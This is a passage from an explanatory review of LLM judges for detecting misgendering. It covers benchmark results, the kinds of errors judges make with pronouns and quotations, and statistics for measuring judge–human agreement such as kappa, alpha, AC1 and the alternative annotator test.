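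GPT-4o's accuracy of 92 per cent was on translations, while GPT-4's 67.5 per cent was on generated English text. These tasks are too different for the gap between the two figures to measure progress between the models, and GPT-4o's accuracy on misgendering could differ from 92 per cent.

Judging gender in a translation is in some ways easier than judging misgendering. The judge seldom has to work out which person a gendered word refers to, because Savoldi and colleagues edited sentences about several people so that each sentence called for only one kind of form. Parliamentary speeches also contain little slang, few insults and no deadnames. The only evidence about gender is English words such as "Mrs" and "he", and the prompt tells the judge to ignore personal names. A judge of misgendering may instead have to apply an individual's preferences.

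Other parts of the task are harder. In Spanish, Italian, Greek and German, adjectives and articles can carry gender as well as nouns and pronouns, so there are more words to check. The judge must also separate grammatical gender from a person's gender, as with *víctima*, and recognise many forms of neutral wording. English has few such complications. Doing well on these translations shows that a judge can spot gendered language, but not that it can tell whether the language is right for a particular person.

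An evaluation in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to testing that second skill. Its LLM judge receives the English source, the translation, one person or thing mentioned in the sentence, and the gender that the translation should give it. This input resembles a very short gender profile. The judge can also score translations that the older method could not. That method compared translations with lists of expected words, and it failed to score at least a fifth of the samples because they used a synonym or a different construction. The researchers first tested the judge on human translations, then compared its judgments with expert annotations.

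### A newer judge on a related task

The judges above all date from early 2025 or earlier. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, used GPT-5.4-mini to classify responses and decide whether each was stereotyped. Two of the researchers also labelled 150 responses, 50 each from sentence completion, an implicit association test and longer writing. On all three tasks, the judge's agreement with each researcher, measured by Cohen's kappa, was nearly as high as the researchers' agreement with each other.

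This result is encouraging, and the study includes a comparison with human–human agreement, which *ProText* lacks. But its conclusion that the quality of the judge is not a significant source of error is too strong. Fifty responses per task leave a wide margin of uncertainty, and a judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still make mistakes that they don't. Stereotyping is also more a matter of opinion than whether "he" fits someone's profile, so agreement on stereotyping is little evidence of agreement on pronouns.

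The study also gave the judge 200 responses a second time, at temperature 0, a setting meant to keep a model's output the same between runs. The judge's label for whether a response was stereotyped changed in 12 of the 200 cases. If a misgendering judge were equally unstable, it could report different rates on two runs over the same texts.

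## Why the labels differ

When a judge and a human annotator label a text differently, the judge may have misread the text or have trouble with some pronouns. But the two may also have followed different rules, or the human label may be mistaken or open to dispute. An overall accuracy figure cannot separate these causes, which need different remedies. A better model might misread fewer texts, but it won't clarify a vague instruction or correct a wrong reference label.

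### Misreading the text

Hossain and colleagues published four of GPT-4's mistakes on *MISGENDERMENDER*, each illustrating a different type of error, with the model's explanations. They did not report how common each type was.

| Text | Human label | GPT-4's label | GPT-4's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insulting post about Ezra Miller, who uses neutral terms, adds that "he would make a decent Flash" | Misgendering | No misgendering | No masculine or feminine word refers to Miller |
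| A post quotes, in order to question it, a claim that calls Elliot Page a woman and uses his deadname | No misgendering | Misgendering | The post calls Page a "woman" and uses his deadname |
| A post asks whether Buck Angel, a transgender man, should go to the women's changing room | No misgendering | Misgendering | The question implies that Angel is a woman |
| The writer used to think of Lil Uzi Vert, who uses neutral terms, as a "he-man" but no longer does | No misgendering | Misgendering | "He-man" is masculine and refers to Lil Uzi Vert |

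GPT-4 misread only the Miller post, where "he" clearly refers to Miller. The prompt asked for an explanation before the label, so the false statement in GPT-4's explanation may have led it to the wrong label.

In the other three cases, GPT-4 found the relevant words and connected them to the right person, but it did not account for the writer quoting, asking a question or describing an abandoned belief. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it had no rule about quotations or questions. Its exception for the past covered wrong terms about the person's past, but not the writer's past opinion, which is what the sentence about Lil Uzi Vert describes. One of the five worked examples contained a "he" that referred to somebody else, but none contained a quotation, a question or a former belief.

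A follow-up question can help show whether the judge misread a post or lacked a rule for it. For the Page post, a tester could ask the judge who is claiming that Page was a woman. If the judge names the writer, it has misread the post. If it says the writer is quoting someone else but still flags the post, it has read the post correctly and needs a rule about quotations.

Asking for marked spans also makes misreadings easier to find. The judge copies out each gendered word and names the person it refers to. For the Miller post, the right answer is "he", referring to Miller. An empty list would mean the judge missed the pronoun, and "he" paired with another person would be a coreference error.

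The spans a judge cites can also show which part of a text it relied on. In the rewrite about Mrs. Thompson that Kotek and colleagues collected, GPT-4o introduced "she" but kept "they" inside a quotation about her. A judge that reports only neutral pronouns and cites the quoted "they" has missed the "she" outside the quotation.

Judges also make mistakes when marking spans. *JuICE* tested them on finding cultural and linguistic errors in long answers, and native speakers confirmed which spans were wrong. The best judge, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of only 0.51. Wrong pronouns are probably easier to locate than culturally odd details, but a person should still check a sample of the spans.

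### Trouble with particular pronouns

A judge might correctly label texts that use *he* or *she* but mislabel texts that use *they* or *xe*. Published tests mostly measure whether models can produce these pronouns, which is a different skill from noticing when a text misuses them.

*Do They Understand Them?* reports how five models performed in July 2025 on an updated version of *MISGENDERED*, in which the model reads a person's pronouns and must then fill a gap with the right one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The neopronoun columns average the published results for *ze*, *e*, *co*, *ae*, *ey*, *xe*, *thon* and *vi*.

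| Model | *He* | *They* | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 89.1 |

The two best models, which newer ones have since replaced, had no general difficulty with *they* or neopronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet was more accurate with *xe* (100 per cent) than with *he*. Weaker or cheaper models did have difficulty, which matters because developers often choose a cheap model to label large numbers of texts.

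Worked examples raised DeepSeek-V3's score on *he* from 21 to 77.9 per cent, so the model probably misinterpreted the task without them. A low score for producing a pronoun therefore doesn't prove that a model would fail to recognise its misuse.

The two tasks also require different things. To fill a gap correctly for someone who uses *xe*, a model must choose a rare word over a much more common one. A judge is given the person's pronouns and only has to check whether "he" is one of them.

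The closest test of recognition in the same study has 19,800 items, each with a name and a pronoun, such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often." The model chooses whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. DeepSeek-V3 scored 95.1 per cent, compared with an average of 27.8 per cent on filling gaps without examples. The 95.1 per cent figure weights *he*, *she* and neopronouns equally, although neopronouns make up about four-fifths of the items. Weighted by the number of items, the score is about 91 per cent. Most errors came from neopronouns paired with male names, where accuracy was 70.1 per cent.

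Claude 4 Sonnet had a different weakness. It scored 98.7 per cent on neopronouns, but only 41.7 per cent when a person with a female name used *he*. A judge that relies on a person's name instead of the pronoun might overlook misgendering, such as when a text calls a transgender woman named Abigail "he".

However, the scoring assumes that everyone who uses *he* is male and everyone who uses a neopronoun is non-binary. It therefore counts "non-binary" as wrong for someone named Abigail who uses *he*, even though that is a reasonable guess. The task also has no items with *they* and doesn't test whether a pronoun is right for a particular person.

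Being able to produce the right words does not guarantee recognition either, since GPT-4 was much better at correcting misgendering than at detecting it.

With neopronouns, correct use may be harder for a judge to recognise than misgendering. A judge can spot a familiar "he" in a text about someone who uses *xe*, but it might take a correct "xe" for a typing error or "fae" for a noun. It would then report that the text contains no pronoun, or flag a correct text.

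Evidence from German shows that the particular neopronoun matters, as does the presence of a second person. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on four pronoun sets: the masculine *er*, the feminine *sie*, and the neopronouns *xier* and *en*. German articles and nouns usually mark gender, as in *der Tierarzt* and *die Tierärztin* for a male and a female vet. The study also used gender-inclusive forms such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*.

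When no earlier sentence specified the pronoun, the models almost always chose *er* or *sie* correctly after a masculine or feminine noun, but almost never chose a neopronoun after a gender-inclusive noun. Once a sentence had used the person's neopronoun, the models could repeat it, but adding sentences about somebody else made them less accurate for every set of pronouns. Across texts with zero to five such sentences, average accuracy was 66.5 per cent for *er*, 63.2 for *sie*, 66.7 for *xier* and 23.5 for *en*.

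In most errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 72 to 84 per cent of its errors, depending on the number of extra sentences. Three human annotators made no errors on a sample of 600 items.

Mewes and colleagues did not test chat or reasoning models, so these results may not apply to current judges. They cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models barely beat chance on English texts about more than one person. A judge of German text has the advantage of a profile that states the pronoun, but it may still confuse two people or encounter forms missing from the dataset, such as *dey*.

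A tester can check a judge directly by changing only the pronoun set and seeing whether the verdict changes. Take Robin Vale, the invented person from earlier sections, and give Robin three alternative profiles:

| Robin's pronouns | Version that should pass | Version that the judge should flag |
|---|---|---|
| *she/her* | "Robin went home because she felt ill." | "Robin went home because he felt ill." |
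| *they/them* | "Robin went home because they felt ill." | "Robin went home because he felt ill." |
| *xe/xem* | "Robin went home because xe felt ill." | "Robin went home because he felt ill." |

If the judge flags "xe felt ill" but passes "she felt ill", it has trouble recognising *xe*. If it fails to flag "he" for Robin only when Robin's profile lists *they*, it is failing to apply that profile. The tester needs many sentences, because one proves little, and several runs of each, because a judge's answer can change between runs. Changing the name to Abigail in a separate test would show whether the judge relies on names.

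The versions must not differ in other ways. Subramonian and colleagues had several problems converting texts between pronoun sets automatically. "His" becomes "their" in "his book" but "theirs" in "the book is his", and verbs must change as well. Their program did not handle a second verb properly, so it could turn "They cry and hug Sarah" into "He cries and hug Sarah". A judge might then react to the bad grammar instead of the pronoun. If a text mentions a second person, that person's pronouns should differ from the target person's in every version, or the swap will also make the sentence ambiguous.

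### Different rules

Two raters can understand a text equally well and still disagree because they apply different rules. Suppose Elizabeth uses *he/him* and accepts masculine terms, and a model writes, "Elizabeth is a girl who loves football. Elizabeth plays every week." The scheme of Subramonian and colleagues counts this text as free of misgendering because it has an extra gendered word but no pronoun. A judge using *MISGENDERMENDER*'s rules would flag it for "girl". Another rater might consider the missing pronoun itself a form of misgendering.

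Raters may also be judging different people in the same text. In a *ProText* original, the writer describes being caught hunting in a national park by a warden, who "gave me a warning". GPT-4o's version begins with a local hunter who "found himself in a confrontation" with the warden, although the original never specified the writer's gender. An annotator looking for any unsupported gender in the rewrite would flag "himself", but a judge asked only about the main person, the warden, would not.

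Judges and annotators can disagree over the spelling of a neopronoun. Subramonian and colleagues note that the object form of "xe" is "xem" in MISGENDERED but "xir" in TANGO. If a profile lists "xem", a judge might flag "xir" as a pronoun from another set while an annotator accepts it as a spelling variant. Listing the accepted variants in the profile would prevent this.

In *MISGENDERMENDER*, the judge's rules also depended on the person's gender identity, but the profile omitted it, although according to the prompt it would be provided. Hossain and colleagues chose worked examples about people of the same gender category as the target person, which gave the judge a hint. A judge that didn't use this hint had to infer the person's identity from their pronouns and accepted terms, and would probably be wrong about a non-binary person who uses *she*.

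Sorting disagreements by type can show that the judge and annotators used different rules or label schemes. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a study of hate speech, a judge and human annotators labelled 900 texts as "hate", "non-hate" or "N/A". They disagreed on 112. In 34 of these cases, one chose "N/A" and the other "non-hate". If the only question is whether a text is hateful, these labels mean the same thing, and merging them raises agreement from 87.6 to 91.3 per cent. A misgendering study could have the same problem if annotators can choose "irrelevant" and the judge can only answer yes or no.

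Among the remaining disagreements, the judge called 58 texts hateful that people had labelled "non-hate", and did the reverse for only 19. This suggests that the judge applied a stricter standard, since random misreadings would probably be less one-sided.

Researchers can test whether the rules are responsible for the disagreement by revising the instructions and measuring again. They write a rule for the disputed type of case, give it to both the judge and the annotators, and have them label new texts. The texts must be new because a rule written to settle particular disputes will settle those. The annotators must take part because the new rule may change their labels as well as the judge's. If disagreement falls more than it does on new texts labelled under the old instructions, the old wording was probably part of the problem.

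On the related task of finding cultural errors, judges in *JuICE* found more of the subtler ones when the prompt defined each category of error and included examples. This improvement doesn't prove that unclear rules caused the earlier mistakes, because examples can also help a model interpret a text. Adding the definitions and the examples separately would show which helped.

### Wrong or uncertain human labels

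Sometimes the reference label itself is doubtful. The annotators labelled the sentence beginning "She was born in 1846" as misgendering Elliot Page. The sentence apparently comes from a set of biographies for which Hossain and colleagues asked the models to write a short article about a named person but focus on someone else in that person's life, whose gendered terms would be wrong for the person named. "She" may therefore refer to a woman in Page's life.

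A sentence about Andreas Krieger, who uses masculine terms, raises the same doubt. It describes a feminine figure in his art and then uses "she", which could refer to him or the figure. The annotators saw any earlier sentences in each biography, and these may have justified their labels. But if the labels are wrong, a judge that correctly answered "no misgendering" would be marked wrong.

The profiles in the paper also appear to contain a mistake. The published table of GPT-4's errors lists "feminine" as the accepted terms for both Elliot Page and Buck Angel, as does the project page by Hossain and colleagues. A table of corrected sentences lists Page the same way. But the paper's first figure gives Page masculine and neutral terms. GPT-4's explanation of the Page post also gives his terms as neutral and masculine, which suggests that its prompt contained the correct profile.

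The evidence about Angel is weaker. GPT-4's output refers to his "masculine gender identity", but that could have come from its training data. The most likely explanation is a misprint, though only the profiles in the released dataset could confirm it. If the mistake were also in the data, the rule-based detectors would have accepted "woman" and flagged "man" for both people.

Other labels are judgement calls, such as the one for the question about Angel and the changing room. If we treat such a label as certain, we count the judge as wrong whenever it disagrees, even though the case is arguable.

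New annotators can settle such disputes by labeling the texts without seeing the earlier labels. They need the same profile and context that the earlier raters had, and a "cannot decide" option. If they consistently agree with the judge, the reference label should change. If they agree with the original annotators, the judge's label is probably wrong. If they are divided, the text is better recorded as unresolved.

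*JuICE* used a related procedure in which two native speakers and two models each marked errors in an answer, and human annotators then checked every marked span. The models could therefore add errors that people had missed. A span stayed in the dataset only if every checker accepted it, but one person checked each span marked by a person, while two checked each span marked by a model. If each checker independently rejected 10 per cent of real errors, the dataset would keep 90 per cent of the real errors marked by people but only 81 per cent of those marked by models. Relabelling is fairer if every text gets the same number of checks, whether a person or a model raised the dispute.

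Checking only the disputed texts creates another bias, because it can correct reference labels in the judge's favour but cannot find mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. In the first section's invented sample of 200 summaries, the judge agreed with the reference labels on 184, or 92 per cent. If new annotators side with the judge on four of the 16 disputed texts, its measured accuracy rises to 94 per cent. But if three of the 184 undisputed labels are also wrong, its true accuracy is only 92.5 per cent. The new annotators should therefore also receive a random sample of undisputed texts, mixed in so that they cannot tell which texts were disputed.

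## How to measure agreement between a judge and human annotators

When misgendering is rare, a judge can give the same label as human annotators on 94 per cent of texts and still be little better than a program that never flags anything. Some measures therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. They define chance differently, so they can give very different values for the same judge.

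### Four measures

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts that two raters label alike. If one rater is the judge and the other is the reference label, percent agreement is the same as accuracy:

> percent agreement = (TP + TN) / N

TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and N is their total. Percent agreement works with any number of categories, but it is high whenever one label is so common that both raters give it to almost every text.

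Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater used each label just as often but assigned the labels at random. For each label, the judge's share is multiplied by the humans' share, and *p*ₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. It suits two raters who have labelled the same texts using two or more unordered categories. With several annotators, researchers often calculate kappa for each pair and report the average.

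The Matthews correlation uses the same four counts:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two sets of labels coded as 0 and 1, so in this form it needs exactly two categories. It equals kappa when the judge and the humans flag the same number of texts. Otherwise it is further from zero, so it penalizes a judge that flags too many texts slightly less than kappa does. It is undefined if either rater gives every text the same label.

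Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

> α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of label pairs on the same text that differ, with each text weighted by its number of labels. *D*ₑ is the share that would differ if pairs were drawn at random from all the labels in the dataset. Alpha allows any number of raters and doesn't require everyone to label every text, so it suits crowd work, where each person may label only a few. A text with only one label contributes nothing. Other versions of alpha handle ordered categories and numerical scores.

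With two raters and two categories, alpha and kappa are usually close. They differ most when one rater flags far more texts than the other, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own flagging rate, while alpha uses the pooled rate.

### GPT-4's agreement on MISGENDERMENDER

Hossain and colleagues did not report kappa for GPT-4, so the statistics below are calculated from the counts that their published scores imply.

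On the X posts, GPT-4 flagged 114 of 1,199 texts (9.5 per cent) and the human labels marked 81 (6.8 per cent) as misgendering. Kappa is therefore:

> *p*ₒ = (61 + 1,065) / 1,199 = 0.939
>
> *p*ₑ = 0.095 × 0.068 + 0.905 × 0.932 = 0.850
>
> κ = (0.939 − 0.850) / (1 − 0.850) = 0.59

The same steps give these results for all three sources:

| GPT-4 against the human labels | X posts | YouTube comments | LLM-generated text |
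|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 61 | 310 | 212 |
| False positives | 53 | 75 | 284 |
| False negatives | 20 | 32 | 51 |
| True negatives | 1,065 | 1,142 | 485 |
| Percent agreement | 93.9% | 93.1% | 67.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85.0% | 64.2% | 51.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 95% confidence interval for kappa | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
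| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

GPT-4's percent agreement with the human labels is almost the same for X posts and YouTube comments, but its kappa is much higher for the comments. Always answering "no misgendering" would match the human labels on 93.2 percent of the X posts, barely below GPT-4's 93.9 percent, but on only 78.1 percent of the YouTube comments.

On generated text, the program would be more accurate than GPT-4. But it would find no misgendering, so its kappa would be 0, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4. Kappa and alpha also differ most here, because GPT-4 flagged almost twice as many texts as the humans did.

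Percent agreement is even harder to compare across tasks with different categories. Kotek and colleagues' judge chose the same pronoun category as the humans for about 71 per cent of rewrites. The four categories were similar in size, so chance agreement was only about 24 per cent, and the kappa calculated from the published scores is about 0.61. GPT-4's kappa on X posts was slightly lower, even though its percent agreement was 94 per cent.

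### Why rare misgendering lowers kappa

Suppose a judge always has a sensitivity of 75.3 per cent and a specificity of 95.3 per cent, as GPT-4 did on X posts. The table shows what happens as misgendering becomes rarer.

| Texts that contain misgendering | Percent agreement | Kappa | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.71 | 94% |
| 20% | 91% | 0.72 | 80% |
| 6.8% | 94% | 0.59 | 54% |
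| 1% | 95% | 0.22 | 14% |

The judge is equally good at recognising misgendering in every row, but from the first row to the last, percent agreement rises by 10 points and kappa falls by more than two-thirds. Kappa falls because chance agreement is very high when misgendering is rare, so a few errors remove much of the possible agreement above chance.

Prevalence also accounts for more than half of the difference in GPT-4's kappa between X posts and YouTube comments. If misgendering had been as common in the posts as in the comments, GPT-4's kappa on the posts would have been about 0.73 instead of 0.59.

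Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. Critics object that an accurate judge can get a low kappa just because the label it is meant to detect is rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of how judges compare answers, omits kappa for this reason, citing a 1990 paper by Cicchetti and Feinstein. Its validation sets are deliberately skewed towards one label, and human annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items in one of them. If the rarer label was used only once, in the one disagreement, kappa would be 0 despite 98 per cent agreement.

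Defenders of kappa reply that a low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge. In the last row of the table, six out of seven flags are wrong, which matters to anyone who has to act on them. Agreement on ordinary texts is easy to reach and adds little to kappa.

### Alternatives to kappa

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports two alternatives. One is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. With two categories it equals 2*p*ₒ − 1, so it is only percent agreement on a different scale. The other, Gwet's AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two categories, that estimate is:

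> *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. This value is small when flags are rare, so AC1 stays high. For the judge in the table above, AC1 rises from 0.71 to 0.95 as misgendering becomes rarer.

AC1 avoids the paradox, but it has a serious drawback for detecting misgendering, as a comparison with the program that never flags anything makes clear:

| | GPT-4, X posts | Never flag, X posts | GPT-4, generated text | Never flag, generated text |
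|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 93.9% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Agreement on misgendering | 0.63 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Agreement on no misgendering | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

On X posts, AC1 is the same to two decimal places for GPT-4 and for a program that never detects misgendering. On generated text, it is much higher for the program than for GPT-4. AC1 can be useful when two labels matter equally and one is rare, but a misgendering detector is meant to find the rare label.

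The last two rows of the table give class-wise agreement, which has a separate value for each label. For misgendering, it is identical to F1. For texts without misgendering, true negatives take the place of true positives:

> agreement on no misgendering = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The two class-wise agreement values show that GPT-4 and the humans mostly agreed about which X posts were harmless but agreed much less about which ones misgendered someone. A single summary value would not show this difference. Class-wise agreement is not corrected for chance, and agreement on misgendering still depends on how common misgendering is, so these values work best alongside kappa and the four counts.

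Some researchers treat a kappa of 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement, and others require 0.80. The same judge can have a kappa of 0.72 on one sample and 0.22 on another, so neither threshold means much unless the prevalence is known.

### High agreement with low kappa in other studies

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models label a medical chatbot's answers, including whether each answer recommended laboratory tests or a specialist. On that question, each pair of models agreed on at least 96 per cent of the answers, but kappa was 0.000 for two pairs and 0.375 for the third. The models almost always answered "no" and seldom agreed about when to answer "yes".

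Kappa averaged 0.118 across all the study's comparisons. Judgments from two of the models led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about how a patient's writing style affected the advice to see a doctor. The study compared models only with one another, so it shows that the choice of judge can change the findings but not which judge was closest to human opinion.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest recent comparison of LLM judges with human labels. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three existing benchmarks. In one of them, MT-Bench, people had compared pairs of chatbot answers and chosen the better one or declared a tie. The judges agreed with the human choice in 79 to 85 per cent of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole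 gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement.

That explanation is probably incomplete. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one-third, but at that rate, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages exclude cases that people had called ties, while the kappas apparently include them. If so, much of the gap may come from the judges' trouble with ties. Misgendering studies should therefore calculate every measure on the same texts, including any that annotators marked "unclear".

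RewardBench, another of the benchmarks, is an extreme case of the kappa paradox. Its standard setup always shows the better answer first, so every human label is "first" and kappa is 0 for every judge. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Similarly, a test set in which every text misgenders someone can only measure sensitivity and cannot produce a useful kappa, however good the judge is.

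A judge that gives the same labels each time it is run does not necessarily agree with people. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests, Qwen 3 8B had the most consistent labels of any judge, with an alpha of 0.992 across runs. It also had the strongest bias towards answers in one position, so it was repeating the same mistake. A misgendering judge that failed to recognise *xe* every time would also appear reliable by this measure.

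Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers.

### Comparison with human–human agreement

Human annotators do not agree perfectly with each other, so a judge's kappa is easier to interpret next to the kappa between annotators. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature reviews, reports both. The average kappa was 0.65 between its LLM judge and each human expert, and 0.70 between pairs of experts. Random scores had a kappa of about 0 with the experts, as expected.

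This comparison is fair because both averages come from pairs of individual raters. Comparing the judge with the majority vote but the humans with one another would favor the judge, because the majority vote is easier to agree with than an individual rater.

On *MISGENDERMENDER*, that mistake would make GPT-4 seem slightly better than a worker. GPT-4's kappa with the majority label was 0.61 across all three sources combined. Two workers had a kappa of about 0.58 with each other, if the workers' 87.4 per cent agreement is an average over pairs and individual workers flagged texts about as often as the majority did. But a single worker's kappa with the majority label was roughly 0.79 to 0.86, which is somewhat inflated because each worker's vote counted towards the majority.

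### The alternative annotator test

A fairer method is to leave one annotator out and compare both that person and the judge with the remaining annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror introduced a procedure based on this comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each text, calculate what share of the remaining annotators chose the judge's label, and what share chose the label of the person left out.
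2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often that person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of an LLM judge. The suggested values are 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
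4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose two annotators label a text "misgendering", a third labels it "no misgendering", and the judge also labels it "misgendering". If we leave out the third annotator, the judge matches both of the others and the third annotator matches neither, so the judge does better. If we leave out one of the first two, the judge and that annotator each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

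One of the paper's datasets is close to this subject. Experts assessed answers to questions from queer teenagers for qualities such as sensitivity and inclusiveness. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 63 per cent of the time, but it still passed against three of the four annotators because the experts often disagreed with one another too. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed against none. All six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

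The result depends heavily on the margin. Across the paper's ten datasets, almost every model passed when the margin was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so researchers need to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

Rare labels are a more serious problem for misgendering. A judge that never flags anything does worse than an annotator only when that annotator and the others all flag a text. If the majority flags 6.8 per cent of texts, this happens in at most 6.8 per cent of cases. That is within the 10-point margin for crowd workers, so the judge would pass on a large enough sample.

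Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, experts gave 89 per cent of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B passed the test for consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time, although its scores across the dataset correlated only weakly with the experts'. They propose weighting each text by the inverse of its label's frequency. The few texts labelled as misgendering would then together count as much as all the others, so a judge that never flags anything should fail.

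The original test also needs to know who labelled what, and each annotator should have labelled at least 30 texts. Crowdsourced data often don't meet these conditions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a version that treats each text's labels as an anonymous set. It draws a random sample of texts, selects three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement and repeats the whole process many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the repetitions,

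> α(with judge) − α(humans only) + 0.1 × [1 − α(humans only)] > 0

If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, alpha may fall by up to 0.04 when the judge replaces a person. Because alpha corrects for chance, a judge that never flags anything is unlikely to pass. If 6.8 per cent of texts contained misgendering and the humans agreed on all of them, adding this judge's labels would reduce alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

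Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for reasoning before the label, judges passed in 35 per cent of judge-dataset pairs, and in 47 per cent when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. No judge passed on the hate speech dataset with the standard prompt.

One image dataset had independently known answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

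About 100 texts were usually enough, but tasks with only two labels need more. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when people barely agree. Neither version of the test appears to have been used on misgendering, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

### Texts with more than one defensible label

All these measures treat disagreement between people mainly as error. This makes sense when an annotator overlooks a pronoun, but it makes less sense for the post about whether Buck Angel should use the women's changing room, where careful readers can reach different conclusions.

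Texts on which annotators disagree can make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues (2025) examined how uncertainty in human labels affects measured agreement with automatic raters. In an invented example, three annotators agree on half the texts and split two to one on the other half, so two annotators agree 67 per cent of the time on average. A judge matches all three on 90 per cent of the undisputed texts and sides with the majority on 60 per cent of the disputed ones, so it agrees with an individual annotator 72 per cent of the time on average. The judge seems to agree with the annotators more than they agree with one another, although it is wrong about one in ten of the texts on which they are unanimous.

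The remedy is to report results separately for texts on which the annotators were unanimous and texts on which they disagreed. Errors on unanimous texts usually point to a fault in the judge, while disagreements on disputed texts may reflect a different but reasonable view.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) use the term rating indeterminacy for cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. If raters must choose only one, people and models may resolve the same doubt differently, and this will be counted as disagreement. Annotators can instead mark every label they consider defensible. For the question about Angel, they might mark both "misgendering" and "no misgendering", so neither answer would count against the judge. For a text that plainly calls Robin "he", only "misgendering" would be acceptable.

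Accepting any label that at least one annotator chose is a cruder solution and can inflate the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority in only 51 per cent. The problem is worse with only two labels, because either label counts as correct whenever annotators disagree. Adding annotators would create more disagreements and raise the judge's score even if its labels did not improve.

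When it matters which annotators hold which view, researchers can compare the judge with each group separately. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed a larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed a smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. A judge could therefore pass against a mostly cisgender panel while disagreeing with the panel's transgender members. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per text from every group.

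They also propose a stricter version of the test for studies that aim to preserve differences of opinion. In this version, the judge fails if it makes the labels less uniform or much more uniform. A judge that always sided with the majority could pass the ordinary test but fail this one, because it would hide the minority view.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts that a single annotator flags, or to annotators from affected groups. This could help with a text that conspicuously avoids someone's pronouns. But researchers should choose the weights before seeing the judge's results, since they could otherwise pick weights that favour the judge.

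### Confidence intervals and results for each pronoun set

Every agreement figure needs a confidence interval, because it comes from a limited sample of texts. GPT-4's kappa of 0.59 on X posts has an interval of 0.51 to 0.68, so the true value could be above or below a threshold of 0.60. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges without intervals. On MT-Bench, the kappas of judges next to each other in the ranking differed by less than 0.01 on average, so many ranks could easily change with a different set of comparisons.

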